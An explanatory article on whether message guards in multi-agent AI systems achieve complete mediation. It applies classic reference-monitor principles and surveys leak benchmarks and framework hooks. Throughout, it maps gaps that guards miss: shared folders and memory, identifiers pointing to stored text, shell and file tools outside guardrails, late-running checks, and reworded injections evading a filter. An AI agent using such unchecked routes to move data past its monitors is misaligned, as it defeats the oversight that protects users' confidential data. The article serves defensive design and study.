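# Can message-layer guards achieve complete mediation in multi-agent AI systems?

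## What is a message guard, and what does complete mediation require?

A message guard is software that inspects the messages AI agents send to each other and may pass, change or block them. Developers use these guards in multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. Complete mediation, a much older idea from computer security, requires a system to check every access to every protected object against its policy. This is hard to achieve with a message guard because agents that exchange messages usually also share files, memory and tools, so one agent can affect another without sending it a message.

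### Agents, tools, messages and handoffs

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model produces text, the program carries out any action the text requests, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next round. The model requests actions by calling tools, which are functions that can, for instance, query a database, read a file or send an email. *Agent definitions*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes an agent as a model packaged with instructions and optional parts such as tools, guardrails and handoffs to other agents.

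A single agent could hold every tool, and OpenAI recommends starting that way. Developers add a specialist agent when part of the work needs different tools, a different model or a different approval policy. Some of these reasons concern security. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* lists isolating capabilities and isolating policies among the few good reasons to add a specialist. One agent can then read confidential records while a different agent writes to the outside world. This separation protects the records only as long as their contents stay with the first agent.

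A message is text that one agent sends to another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) writes it as a triple (a₁, a₂, msg), meaning sender, receiver and text, and models each agent as a language model with a set of tools and a memory. Some systems broadcast messages to all agents, while others deliver them from one agent to another. In a handoff, one agent transfers control of the conversation to another. In OpenAI's software kit, a handoff appears to the model as a tool, so calling "transfer_to_refund_agent" puts the refund agent in charge. To keep the first agent in charge, a developer offers the second agent as an ordinary tool instead. These are now standard product features. Version 1.0 of Microsoft's Agent Framework (2026) includes handoff, group chat and three other ways of coordinating agents.

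### What a message guard does

A guard is usually middleware, which is code that sits between two components and handles what passes between them. Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes three places for it in the Agent Framework: around a whole run of an agent, around each tool call, and around each request to the underlying model. The middleware receives the content, may alter it, and then either calls the next component or stops. One sample program returns a refusal without running the agent if the latest user message contains the word "password" or "secret". A check around a tool call is a tool gate rather than a message guard, because it decides whether a requested action happens, regardless of what the agents have written to each other.

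Guards differ in what they do with a suspicious message. Many defences isolate the agent that sent it or cut that agent's links to the others. *SAIGuard* (2026) proposes cleaning or regenerating the message instead, so the team can keep working. The middleware in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) breaks each outgoing message into separate claims, releases a screened version, and records each claim's history for later audit.

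*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a fairly complete design from Oracle, represents everything the guard handles as an event with a type, a sender, a receiver, a payload and a context. The guard takes the event, the events before it and the owner's policy, and returns one of four decisions: allow, reflect (let the event through but give the agent feedback), confirm (wait for the user's approval) or block. Ordinary code checks whether a route between two agents is permitted and whether the message has an accepted format, and a separate language model judges the content. If checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, the design cut the rate of successful attacks by 71.5 to 86.3 percent compared with unguarded agents.

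MAS-Guard checks messages and, where an agent's software allows it, also tool calls and tool results inside the agent's loop. If a third party runs the agent and offers only an external interface, the guard can check only what crosses that interface. In both cases, Kachuee and colleagues assume that the guard can observe and intercept the events made available by the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. The guard makes no decision about an interaction that produces no such event.

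### The reference monitor

The standard for judging this kind of mechanism dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on the problem. The panel was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate access. Existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users, which did not help against an attack from inside it. The panel concluded that whatever controls the running of programs had to limit each program to the data and other programs its user was authorised to reach.

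Anderson divided the system into subjects, such as users and programs, which make accesses, and objects, such as files, devices and other programs, which subjects access. A matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object lists the permitted kinds of access, for example "read" or "write". The reference monitor is the idea of a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes with this list. An actual implementation has to meet three requirements:

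- It must be tamperproof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The reasoning behind the second requirement matters most for agents. Anderson argued that any program exempted from checking, perhaps for speed, becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must itself be tamperproof and small enough to analyse. Each exemption therefore enlarges what was later called the trusted computing base, which is all the components whose failure could break the policy. In a system with a message guard, that base includes the guard, the orchestration layer that brings messages to it, and any language model it uses as a judge. Whether these components can be protected and analysed in practice is a separate problem from whether they cover every access.

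Anderson's worked example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also not safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

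The study also described a case that could work on the computers of the time. A database query system could be secure if its mechanism checked all references to the database and if users could use only the query system and couldn't write their own programs. Anderson added that the people who built and maintained the system would have to be trustworthy. Because users can't write programs, queries are their only way to reach the data, so a check on queries mediates their access to it.

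### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The third is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper pictures protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a guard at the door. The guard provides little protection if the object can also be reached through a second, unguarded door.

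They drew three consequences from the principle, and each applies to agents. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so a workflow breaks it by restoring saved state after a crash without a check. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and a line of text such as "the planner approved this" does not prove that the planner wrote it. Finally, designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change. Suppose an agent stores an approved customer summary in memory and someone later withdraws the approval. Unless the system checks again when another agent requests the summary, that agent can still read it despite the withdrawal.

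Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the mechanisms that users share. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every shared mechanism, especially one with shared variables, is a potential path for information between its users. Multi-agent systems rely heavily on such mechanisms, since agents often coordinate through shared memory or files.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the 1975 principles to language-model agents. It proposes the AgentSandbox framework and describes examining all inbound and outbound messages as the framework's form of complete mediation. A long-lived agent holds the user's personal data and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent starts with no personal data and can obtain it only through a component that checks each request. A firewall inspects everything the temporary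 agent exchanges with outside services. The claim of complete mediation is reasonable under those conditions because the checked exchanges are the only ones available, which is also why Anderson's query system could be secure. The claim would not hold for a system that inspected messages just as thoroughly but also gave its agents a shared folder.

### Whether a check happens and whether it decides correctly

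Complete mediation requires a check at every access, but it does not guarantee that the check reaches the right decision. People who discuss guards often confuse the two.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows that a guard can check a message and still decide wrongly. The guard operates at six points in a team of agents, including where an agent receives a tool result or reads from memory. It scores each sentence for similarity in meaning to 20 known attack phrases. A score of 0.60 or more blocks the text, a score from 0.42 up to 0.60 cuts it to its first two sentences, and anything lower passes. The guard blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of five agent models. On Qwen, an open model, it reduced the success of direct prompt attacks from 80 to 3 percent. When the attacker reworded the instructions to avoid the listed phrases, success on the same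 model fell only from 63 to 60 percent, and on two other models it did not fall at all. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, so small differences mean little, but the guard was clearly much less effective against the reworded attacks.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, because a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to allow access that should be denied, and may go unnoticed. Permission lists work well for routes and message formats, but they are much harder to write for the meaning of free text.

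*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that runs whenever an agent's input or output crosses the boundary of its host computer. Even then, whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions it cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions must therefore either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

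A guard can also fail while judging every message correctly, if the harmful access takes place somewhere else. Attack success rates do not separate this failure from misjudgement, since they count an attack as successful whether the guard misjudged it or never received it. A better classifier can correct misjudgements, but it cannot stop an access that never reaches it.

### The records-and-mail team

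An invented example illustrates the difference. A company runs three agents: a planner that receives requests from staff and assigns the steps, a records agent that reads customer files, and a mail agent that can send email. All three use a shared folder, a long-term memory store that keeps notes from one task to the next, a ticket tool for tracking work, and a workflow state that records which steps are finished and with what result. The company's policy is that no content of a customer file may reach the mail agent without approval. Suppose that a message guard inspects every message between the agents and detects customer data in any wording.

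The team's permissions fit into a matrix of Anderson's kind, turned on its side and with a column added for the guard:

| Object | Planner | Records agent | Mail agent | Does the message guard check the access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | send, receive | send, receive | send, receive | Yes |
| Customer files | none | read | none | No |
| Email tool | none | none | send | No |
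| Shared folder | read, write | read, write | read, write | No |
| Long-term memory store | read, write | read, write | read, write | No |
| Ticket tool | read, update | read, update | read, update | No |
| Workflow state | read, write | read, write | read, write | No |

Whether this guard achieves complete mediation depends on the policy it is meant to enforce. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in the entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, calls for a reference monitor for specific access control policies, which the organisation must name. If the policy covers which messages the system delivers, the protected objects are the messages, and mediation is complete because the guard checks all of them. But the company's actual policy covers what the mail agent can learn from customer files. The relevant accesses then include every way the agent could obtain the files' contents,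 and the guard checks only one of these, so mediation is incomplete.

Suppose the records agent saves a summary of a complaint in the shared folder as part of its normal work, and the mail agent later opens the folder to fetch an attachment. The summary is now part of the mail agent's input, but the guard had nothing to inspect because neither agent sent the other a message. This can happen even if neither agent is malicious or compromised. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes corrupt or out-of-date state spreading by the same mechanism, from one agent or user to another through shared memory.

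Both agents also stayed within the permissions in the matrix. The records agent may write to the folder, the mail agent may read from it, and the mail agent never opened a customer file. A monitor that checked each access against the matrix would have approved them all. The company's policy, however, restricts where information goes after an authorised agent has read it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and noted that few systems of their time attempted it.

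Approval raises a similar difficulty. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) treats the ability to deliver a message, the authority to approve an action and the ability to carry it out as three separate relations, which may involve different parties. The planner can pass on a statement that a manager has approved a disclosure, even if the planner has no authority to approve it. A guard that reads the statement still has to establish from another source whether the manager gave that approval.

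Complete mediation for the company's policy would thus require a check on every route from a customer file to the mail agent. Some routes, such as the folder, are meant to carry information. Others are covert channels, which carry it through something nobody intended for communication, such as when a step finishes.

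## By what routes can one agent affect another?

One agent can affect another through anything the first can change and the second can later observe. Developers create most of these routes on purpose, and their systems depend on them.

### Ordinary routes

Early multi-agent frameworks gave each agent its own memory, and agents exchanged information only through messages. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this led to redundancy, fragmented context and heavy message traffic as teams and tasks grew. Later designs added stores that every agent can use. An agent leaves information in the shared space and other agents check it later, a pattern that *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) calls indirect communication. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* also notes that simple global sharing lacks access control based on an agent's role or permissions.

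Biologists use the term "stigmergy" for coordination through a shared environment. An ant leaves a scent trail, and other ants follow it without having met the first one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as the equivalents for language-model agents.

The table below lists the main intended routes, with a harmless example of each from the records-and-mail team.

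| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct message | The planner asks the mail agent to send a delivery notice. |
| Shared conversation history | The records agent mentions in the common conversation that a search will take a minute, and the mail agent reads this on its next turn. |
| Workflow state | The records agent marks its step as finished, and the mail agent starts work. |
| Long-term memory | The planner stores a note that newsletters go out on Tuesdays, and the mail agent retrieves it a week later. |
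| Files | The records agent saves a blank claim form in the shared folder, and the mail agent attaches it to an email. |
| Tool arguments and results | The planner sets a ticket's priority to "urgent", and the mail agent sees the new priority when it looks up the ticket. |
| Logs | The mail agent's log records a failed delivery, and the planner reads the log and schedules another attempt. |
| Instruction and configuration files | The planner updates a style guide that all the agents load at start-up, and the mail agent's next email uses the new greeting. |
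| Outside services | The planner books a meeting in an online calendar, and the mail agent looks up the time for the invitation. |

A log becomes a route as soon as another agent can read it, but logs are easy to overlook because developers think of them as output. A change to an instruction file can affect every later run of every agent that loads it. Outside services are the hardest to check because someone else operates them. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) uses the records of a stranger's public wiki to reconstruct how agents in one evaluation coordinated through it.

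Agents may use a shared store even if nobody has told them it is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for named values. The instructions presented the store as part of each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, and the agents had no tool for sending messages. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, another had to do the same for 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. Each agent saved its own sum (34 and 39), checked the store again, read the other's entry and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

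The researchers built two independent versions of the experiment and compared shared stores with private ones. With a shared store, both agents found the answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but with private stores they never did. The behaviour varied greatly between models. Of the nine tested, four read another agent's entry in nearly every run of the original version, and two never did. The behaviour also depended on one ordinary sentence telling agents to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-6-astra fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50. The experiment does not establish that any agent meant to communicate, but a message guard would have had nothing to inspect either way.

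### From a list to a graph

Routes can combine, so a list of them is not enough to tell whether a set of checks is complete. A graph shows the combinations. Each agent or object is a point, and arrows show the direction in which information moves. A write is an arrow from an agent to an object, a read is an arrow from an object to an agent, and a message is an arrow from one agent to another. A tool call can add two arrows, one for the arguments sent to the tool and one for the results it returns.

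In this graph, the complaint summary from the earlier example followed the path customer files → records agent → shared folder → mail agent. Other paths mix shared data with messages. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes a value that an agent reads from a database, writes to memory and later forwards to another agent. A system can pass separate tests of its database queries and its memory and still leak the value, because neither test covers the whole path.

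For a policy that keeps information in a restricted source from reaching a forbidden recipient, **the checkpoints give complete mediation only if every path from the source to the recipient crosses at least one of them.** We can test this on the graph by deleting every arrow that has a check on it and seeing whether a path remains.

A perfect message guard removes all the message arrows, but the paths through the shared folder, memory store, ticket tool and workflow state remain, so the records-and-mail team fails the test.

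The graph also helps the company decide where to add checks. Every path starts with the arrow from the customer files to the records agent, so a single check there would cover them all. But the records agent has to read the files to do its job, and a check at that point can't determine where the contents will end up. If the company leaves that arrow unchecked, it needs at least six checks, because the records agent has six routes to the mail agent, no two of which share an arrow: a direct message, a route through the planner, and one through each of the four shared objects. Six are enough if they cover messages to the mail agent from each of the other two agents and the mail agent's reads from each shared object.

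Computer scientists had already used this method for ordinary distributed systems. *Directed Multicut with linearly ordered terminals* (2014) describes how Jaeger and others treated placing security checks as a search for the smallest set of arrows that blocks every flow from less trustworthy components to more trustworthy ones. *PACE* (2026) applies the idea to individual tool calls. Checks cover every unsafe path to a call only if they are placed on the call itself or on every argument that carries protected or untrusted data.

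Guttman and Rowe (2014), in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, gave this reasoning a mathematical basis. They modelled a system as locations joined by one-way channels. They defined no disclosure from a source to an observer to mean that everything the observer could see is compatible with everything the source could have done. A cut is a set of channels that separates the source from the observer. They proved that if nothing about the source is disclosed at the cut, nothing is disclosed to an observer on the far side.

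A company rarely wants to block everything, so the second result, which covers partial disclosure, is more useful in practice. Suppose the checks let through only the category of a complaint, such as "billing". An observer beyond the cut can then work out that the complaint was one of the possible billing complaints, but cannot narrow it down any further, however complicated the system beyond the cut is.

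The proof requires the cut to separate source and observer even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. This condition is stricter than the test above, and it is needed because two agents can learn about each other from a common source. If the planner sends the same ticket number to the records agent and the mail agent, the mail agent can infer which file the records agent is opening, although the records agent has sent it nothing. The model also assumes that channels stay fixed while the system runs. An agent that creates a file or connects a new tool adds arrows, so a team that passed the test can later fail it.

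The test can also miss an unchecked path if the developer leaves an arrow out of the graph. Unintended routes, such as the timing of an agent's actions, are especially easy to leave out.

### Counting the unchecked paths

Three agents form 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs, counting planner to mail agent and mail agent to planner separately. A message guard can check the direct route in each pair. Every object that all three agents can read and write gives each pair another path, in which one agent writes to the object and the other reads it. The team's four shared objects therefore add 4 × 6 = 24 paths that message checks do not cover.

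For n agents and m such objects, the number of two-step paths is:

m × n × (n − 1)

A fifth shared object would raise the team's total from 24 to 30, while a fourth agent would double it to 48.

These totals are a poor measure of risk. Only 4 of the 24 paths run from the records agent to the mail agent, the direction the company's policy restricts. The count leaves out longer paths, such as those through the planner, and gives a ticket's priority field the same weight as a folder full of documents. Closing 23 of the 24 paths would reduce the total to one, but customer data could still leak through the remaining path.

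Experiments confirm that team size is a poor guide to how often information leaks between agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with teams of different sizes and structures and measured how often a protected value reached an unauthorized agent that the larger team had introduced. When every agent could contact every other, this happened in 45.6 percent of scenarios with four agents, 44.1 percent with seven and 44.7 percent with ten, although the number of ordered pairs of agents grew from 12 to 90.

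The way information travelled made a much larger difference. In a seven-agent hierarchy with the same underlying model, the rate was 49.9 percent in the LangGraph framework and 24.7 percent in AutoGen. The gap was widest when a value had to pass through at least one intermediate agent, with rates of 60.3 percent in LangGraph and 2.8 percent in AutoGen. LangGraph kept earlier information in shared state, where later agents could find it. In AutoGen, each agent had to repeat the value in a new message, and it often got lost. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this a likely explanation but do not rule out others, such as differences in scheduling. If they are right, shared state can carry confidential data more reliably than the messages a guard inspects.

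### What AgentLeak measured

AgentLeak, a benchmark released in February 2026, measures how often sensitive data appears in each of seven channels. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but the task requires only 3 of them. Any other private field that appears in a channel counts as a leak. Half of the scenarios involve no attack, a quarter involve a weak attack and a quarter involve a strong one.

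Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each attempted every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator gave work to a second agent. Excluding 21 failed or incomplete runs left 4,979 paired runs.

The scoring method checked first for planted marker strings, then for recognisable formats such as social security numbers. A language model then checked the remaining text for paraphrased private facts. On a test set of 1,000 text segments, the full method found 93.4 percent of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of harmless segments. The language model was essential because 82 percent of the leaks it helped to detect were paraphrases.

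The seven channels did not receive equal attention:

| Channel | Extent of testing | Result in multi-agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 4,979 runs | 27.2 percent leaked |
| Messages between agents | 4,979 runs | 68.8 percent leaked |
| Shared memory | 4,979 runs | 46.7 percent leaked |
| Tool inputs | 100 scenarios per model | 62 to 86 percent leaked, depending on the model |
| Logs | 100 scenarios per model | Higher than tool inputs; 85 against 74 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
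| Tool results | One demonstration run per model | One leaked item per run |
| Artifacts, such as files the system produces | Demonstration only | No rate given |

The single agent leaked private data in its final output in 43.2 percent of runs, and the pair of agents did so less often. But the pair leaked in 68.9 percent of runs when messages and memory are also counted. In 2,076 runs, or 41.7 percent, the final output was clean but a message or a memory entry contained private data. That figure is a share of all runs, although AgentLeak's summary calls it a share of violations. An audit of final outputs would have missed about 60 percent of the runs that leaked in any of the three channels.

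An audit of messages would have done far better. Every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so a perfect inspector of messages would have flagged nearly all the leaking runs. This supports using message guards as alarms. A guard would still have been an incomplete barrier, because blocking a message does not remove the same value from shared memory, where the other agent can read it.

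The defences that AgentLeak tested worked only on the channels where they were applied. In scenarios without attacks, a filter on final outputs cut leakage in those outputs from 48 to 1 percent but left internal leakage at 31 percent. A prototype that screened messages and memory writes reduced internal leakage from 31.5 to 2.4 percent in 120 scenarios, but task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. Current guards still leave some channels uncovered. The event types that Kachuee and colleagues list for MAS-Guard correspond to four of AgentLeak's channels (final outputs, messages, tool inputs and tool results) and do not include memory accesses, log entries or artifacts.

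AgentLeak's percentages do not predict how often a real company's system would leak. Most of the private data was synthetic, all the scenarios were in English, the teams had only two agents, and the frameworks ran in their default configurations. The models are now well behind the best available. The rates also varied with the set-up. A smaller test without attacks found leaks through messages in 28 to 35 percent of runs, depending on the framework, compared with 69.3 percent of the attack-free runs in the main experiment. AgentLeak attributes the higher main figure to attacks, but this cannot be right, since the rate under strong attack was slightly lower, at 66.3 percent.

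A leak in this benchmark can also occur without a breach. A coordinator that gives a trusted colleague an unnecessary diagnosis has broken the scenario's rule, even if no outsider ever sees it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal exposure, where private data enters an agent's working context, from external leakage, where an attacker can recover it from something visible. AgentLeak's figures for messages and memory mostly concern internal exposure. This is the relevant measure for the records-and-mail team because the company's policy forbids the mail agent to receive the data at all.

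Ogundoyin and Ikram took their 485 scenarios from AgentLeak and also ran them in eight frameworks with a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Tool inputs and tool results had the highest leakage rates, followed by artifacts, then messages and shared memory. A fixed program supplied the tool traffic in these tests, so the order could differ with live tools.

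## Which of these routes do current agent frameworks check?

Agent frameworks provide hooks, points where a developer can insert code to inspect, change or stop what passes through. The official documentation describes hooks for many tool calls and some messages between agents, but very few for shared state. Developers can often add checks that a framework lacks, so a missing hook does not always leave a route unchecked in the finished system.

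### Guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents in Python or JavaScript, calls its automatic checks guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, as of November 2026, gives three rules for when they run:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent comes first in the chain.
- An output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final answer.
- A tool guardrail covers only the function tool to which the developer attached it. A function tool is ordinary code that the developer makes available to the model.

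Suppose the records-and-mail team uses this kit. The planner receives a request and hands over to the records agent, which hands over to the mail agent to write the final answer. The planner's input guardrail checks the request and the mail agent's output guardrail checks the answer. The records agent is neither first nor last, so any input or output guardrails the developer gave it don't run. This is easy to miss because the developer sets guardrails on each agent, so the records agent's configuration would look complete.

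Guardrails can also run too late to stop a tool call. By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent, which saves time. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, as of March 2026, warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. By then, the planner could have changed a ticket or written to the shared folder, and stopping the run would not undo that. Developers can make the input guardrail finish before the agent starts, as OpenAI does in its November example. Output guardrails always run after the agent has finished, so they can withhold the answer but can't prevent the tool calls that came before it.

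A guardrail that runs at the right time can still apply the wrong rule. The March guide includes a sample guardrail that should refuse maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it refuses everything except maths homework. The November guide has a similar sample with the correct condition.

### Tools outside the guardrails

Tool guardrails are the closest of the three to complete mediation. They run on every call to their tool, both before and after it acts, and they can refuse the call, replace its result or stop the run. But they cover only function tools. The Python edition of *Guardrails*, as of April 2026, lists several exceptions:

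- tools that OpenAI hosts, which include web search, file search, a code interpreter, image generation and remote tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools
- built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or edit files
- handoffs, which look like tools to the model but run through separate code
- agents that the developer offers to other agents as tools, because the method for doing this has no direct setting for tool guardrails

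Tools from local MCP servers are not on this list. In August 2026 the security company Arcjet reported that, according to OpenAI's guide, tool guardrails also apply to these tools if the developer configures them.

These exceptions matter for shared files because shell commands and file edits are two of the most common ways for an agent to read and write files, and neither triggers a tool guardrail. The records agent could save a complaint summary with the file-editing tool, and the mail agent could open it with a shell command.

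The developer can put a check elsewhere for some of these tools. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of its tools guide, explains where each one runs as of June 2026. Hosted tools run on OpenAI's servers alongside the model, so the developer's program does not carry out the call and has fewer opportunities to check it. For file edits, the developer must supply the code that creates, updates and deletes files. A check in each of these three operations would cover every edit made with the tool, but not a shell command that changes the same file. The developer also supplies the code that runs shell commands on their own machine. When shell commands run in a container at OpenAI, the guide tells developers not to set an approval function, but they can turn off network access or limit it to a list of approved domains.

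OpenAI also offers agents that work in a sandbox, a separate workspace with its own files. OpenAI's *Concepts*, as of June 2026, describes how a developer can run an agent's shell commands and file edits under a particular user account and set which accounts may read or write each file. These permissions apply to both tools, so they close the gap between them. However, they do not track where information goes. If the records agent may read a customer file and write to a folder that the mail agent can open, it can copy the file's contents there without breaking any file permission.

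A sandbox can also carry files from one run to the next. The developer's list of starting files covers only a new workspace, but a later run can resume an old one or start from a saved copy. Reviewing the list would therefore miss files left by an earlier run, such as a summary from last week.

Human approval covers more of the workflow than input and output guardrails do. If a tool requires approval, the kit pauses the run before the tool acts, even when the call comes after a handoff or from an agent running inside another agent's tool call. Developers can also require approval before one agent calls another as a tool.

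### Handoffs and shared conversations

By default, an agent that receives a handoff gets the entire previous conversation, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, as of February 2026. If the records agent has looked up a customer file, that conversation can include the lookup and its result.

The hook for this route is an input filter, a function that takes the conversation and returns the version the next agent will receive. The developer has to add one. The developer can set a single filter for a whole run, but a filter on an individual handoff overrides it, so an exception added for convenience can remove the general check from that handoff.

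OpenAI supplies a ready-made filter that removes tool calls from the conversation. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, as of May 2026, records that version 0.13.0 fixed a fault that had left MCP and reasoning items in the filtered conversation. Version 0.6.0 also changed the conversation's format by packing it into a single message by default, and version 0.7.0 made this optional again. A filter written for one format may miss the same data in the other, so developers need to retest their filters after an update.

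Agents can also share a conversation without a handoff by using the same session, where the kit stores the history. After each run, the kit saves the new items, including tool calls, and before the next run it adds the history to the agent's input. In an example from OpenAI's *Sessions*, as of March 2026, a support agent and a billing agent use the same session, and both receive the same history. No input filter runs because there is no handoff. Each agent starts its own run, so its input guardrail does run, but OpenAI describes that guardrail as a check on the user's input and not on stored history.

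A developer can write a custom session and put checks in its four operations, which read items, add items, remove the latest item and clear the history. None of these operations receives the name of the agent using the session. To let the support agent read something that the billing agent may not, the developer would have to identify the agent some other way, such as by giving each agent its own session object. Otherwise, the session's checks can't meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement to identify the source of every request.

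### A message that contains only an identifier

The Microsoft Agent Framework has agent middleware for agent runs, function middleware for tool calls and chat middleware for model requests (Microsoft documentation, February 2026). Agent middleware is the natural place for a message guard because it receives the agent's identity and the conversation's list of messages (Microsoft, January 2026).

Workflows in this framework also have shared state. A workflow consists of steps called executors, which can be agents or ordinary code. Microsoft, in its May 2026 documentation on state, recommends shared state where passing data directly in messages is not feasible or efficient, and gives an example that counts the words in a file:

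1. The first executor receives the path of a file and reads the text.
2. It creates a random identifier and stores the text in shared state under that identifier.
3. It sends the identifier to the second executor.
4. The second executor uses the identifier to fetch the text, counts the words and sends the total.

This is sensible programming, since copying a long document into every message would be wasteful. But the text never appears in a message:

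| Stage | Message | Shared state |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the first executor | The file's path | Nothing from the file |
| First executor to second | A random identifier | The full text |
| Result from the second executor | A number | The full text |

Both executors are ordinary code, so agent middleware would not run for either. Suppose the company adapts the example by replacing the executors with the records agent and the mail agent. A guard now inspects every message between them. The records agent stores a customer's complaint and sends the identifier, which in Microsoft's C# version is a string of 32 letters and digits. Even a guard that detects customer data in any wording would correctly pass this message, because the message contains no customer data. The mail agent then uses the identifier to read the whole complaint.

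The guard has some control here. The identifier is random, so if the guard blocks it, the mail agent cannot find the text. But the identifier for a confidential complaint looks just like the one for a blank form, so the guard has no basis for deciding which to block, and blocking them all would stop legitimate work. The guard loses even this limited control if the developer stores the text under a fixed name, such as "latest_complaint", because the mail agent can then find it without receiving a message.

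A more capable guard could look up the identifier and inspect the stored text before passing the message. It would need to recognise identifiers and access the shared state, and the text would have to stay unchanged until the mail agent read it. A check on each read from shared state would not depend on these conditions. Microsoft's documentation on state does not describe a hook for reads or writes.

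The same documentation warns about a route between separate tasks. An agent in a workflow keeps its conversation from one run to the next, so if a company reuses a workflow object, the second run can access material from the first. Two workflows can also share data by accident if a developer builds both from the same executor objects. In the records-and-mail team, details of one customer's complaint could turn up while the agents are working on another customer's request. No agent sends a message from the first task to the second, so a message guard has nothing to check. Microsoft recommends creating new agents and a new workflow for each task, which removes this route.

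### Runtime messages in AutoGen

AutoGen, a predecessor of the Agent Framework, has a hook specifically for messages. Its agents communicate through a runtime, the program that delivers messages. According to Microsoft's *autogen_core* (October 2025), an agent can send a message to one recipient or publish it to a topic that other agents subscribe to. Only the runtime is supposed to call the function that receives an agent's messages. A developer can add an intervention handler to the runtime to log, change or drop messages before delivery. If agents follow these rules, every message passes through the runtime, so the handler can achieve complete mediation for a policy about message delivery.

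A message-layer guard can't check everything the agents exchange. Microsoft's reference lists a function that gives a program direct access to an agent's underlying object. Microsoft discourages its use, but code that has the object can read or change the agent without sending a message. Another function restores the saved state of the whole runtime, including all its agents, and this data doesn't arrive as messages either. Saltzer and Schroeder extended complete mediation to recovery to cover cases like this.

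In one of the reference's examples, an agent receives a message and puts it in an ordinary queue outside the runtime, where the main program reads it. The intervention handler can check the message on its way to the agent, but it does not run when the program reads the queue. If a second agent read from the same queue, the two agents would have a route that the handler did not cover.

### Shared stores in LangGraph

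LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an application as a graph of nodes, each of which runs code or calls a model. The nodes share state, and the developer can add a store that keeps data from one conversation to the next. According to LangChain's *Stores*, as of July 2026, any node can use the store and access its contents from any conversation.

The store divides its contents into namespaces, such as ("alice", "memories"), which work like folders. Namespaces don't restrict access, because the code in each node chooses which namespace to read. A search matches every namespace that starts with the given prefix, so searching for ("alice",) returns everything under ("alice", "memories") and ("alice", "preferences").

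This could easily cause an accidental leak in the records-and-mail team. Say the records agent saves notes under ("team", "complaints") and the planner saves mailing dates under ("team", "schedules"). If the mail agent's code searches ("team",) for a date, it may also receive the complaint notes. The developer can prevent this by searching the full namespace, ("team", "schedules").

Audits of the store can also miss data without warning. A search returns at most ten items by default and doesn't indicate when it leaves others out. A script that looked for customer data with a single default search would miss most of a large store.

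Tools can read and write the store directly. In an example from LangChain, as of November 2026, one tool saves a user's details and returns only a short confirmation, and a second tool can fetch the details later. A check on the first tool's arguments or the second tool's result would receive the details, but a guard that inspected only the agent's later message about the first tool's result might receive just the confirmation. Checks on both tools would cover this exchange, but not a node that writes to the store in its own code without calling a tool, as a sample in *Stores* does.

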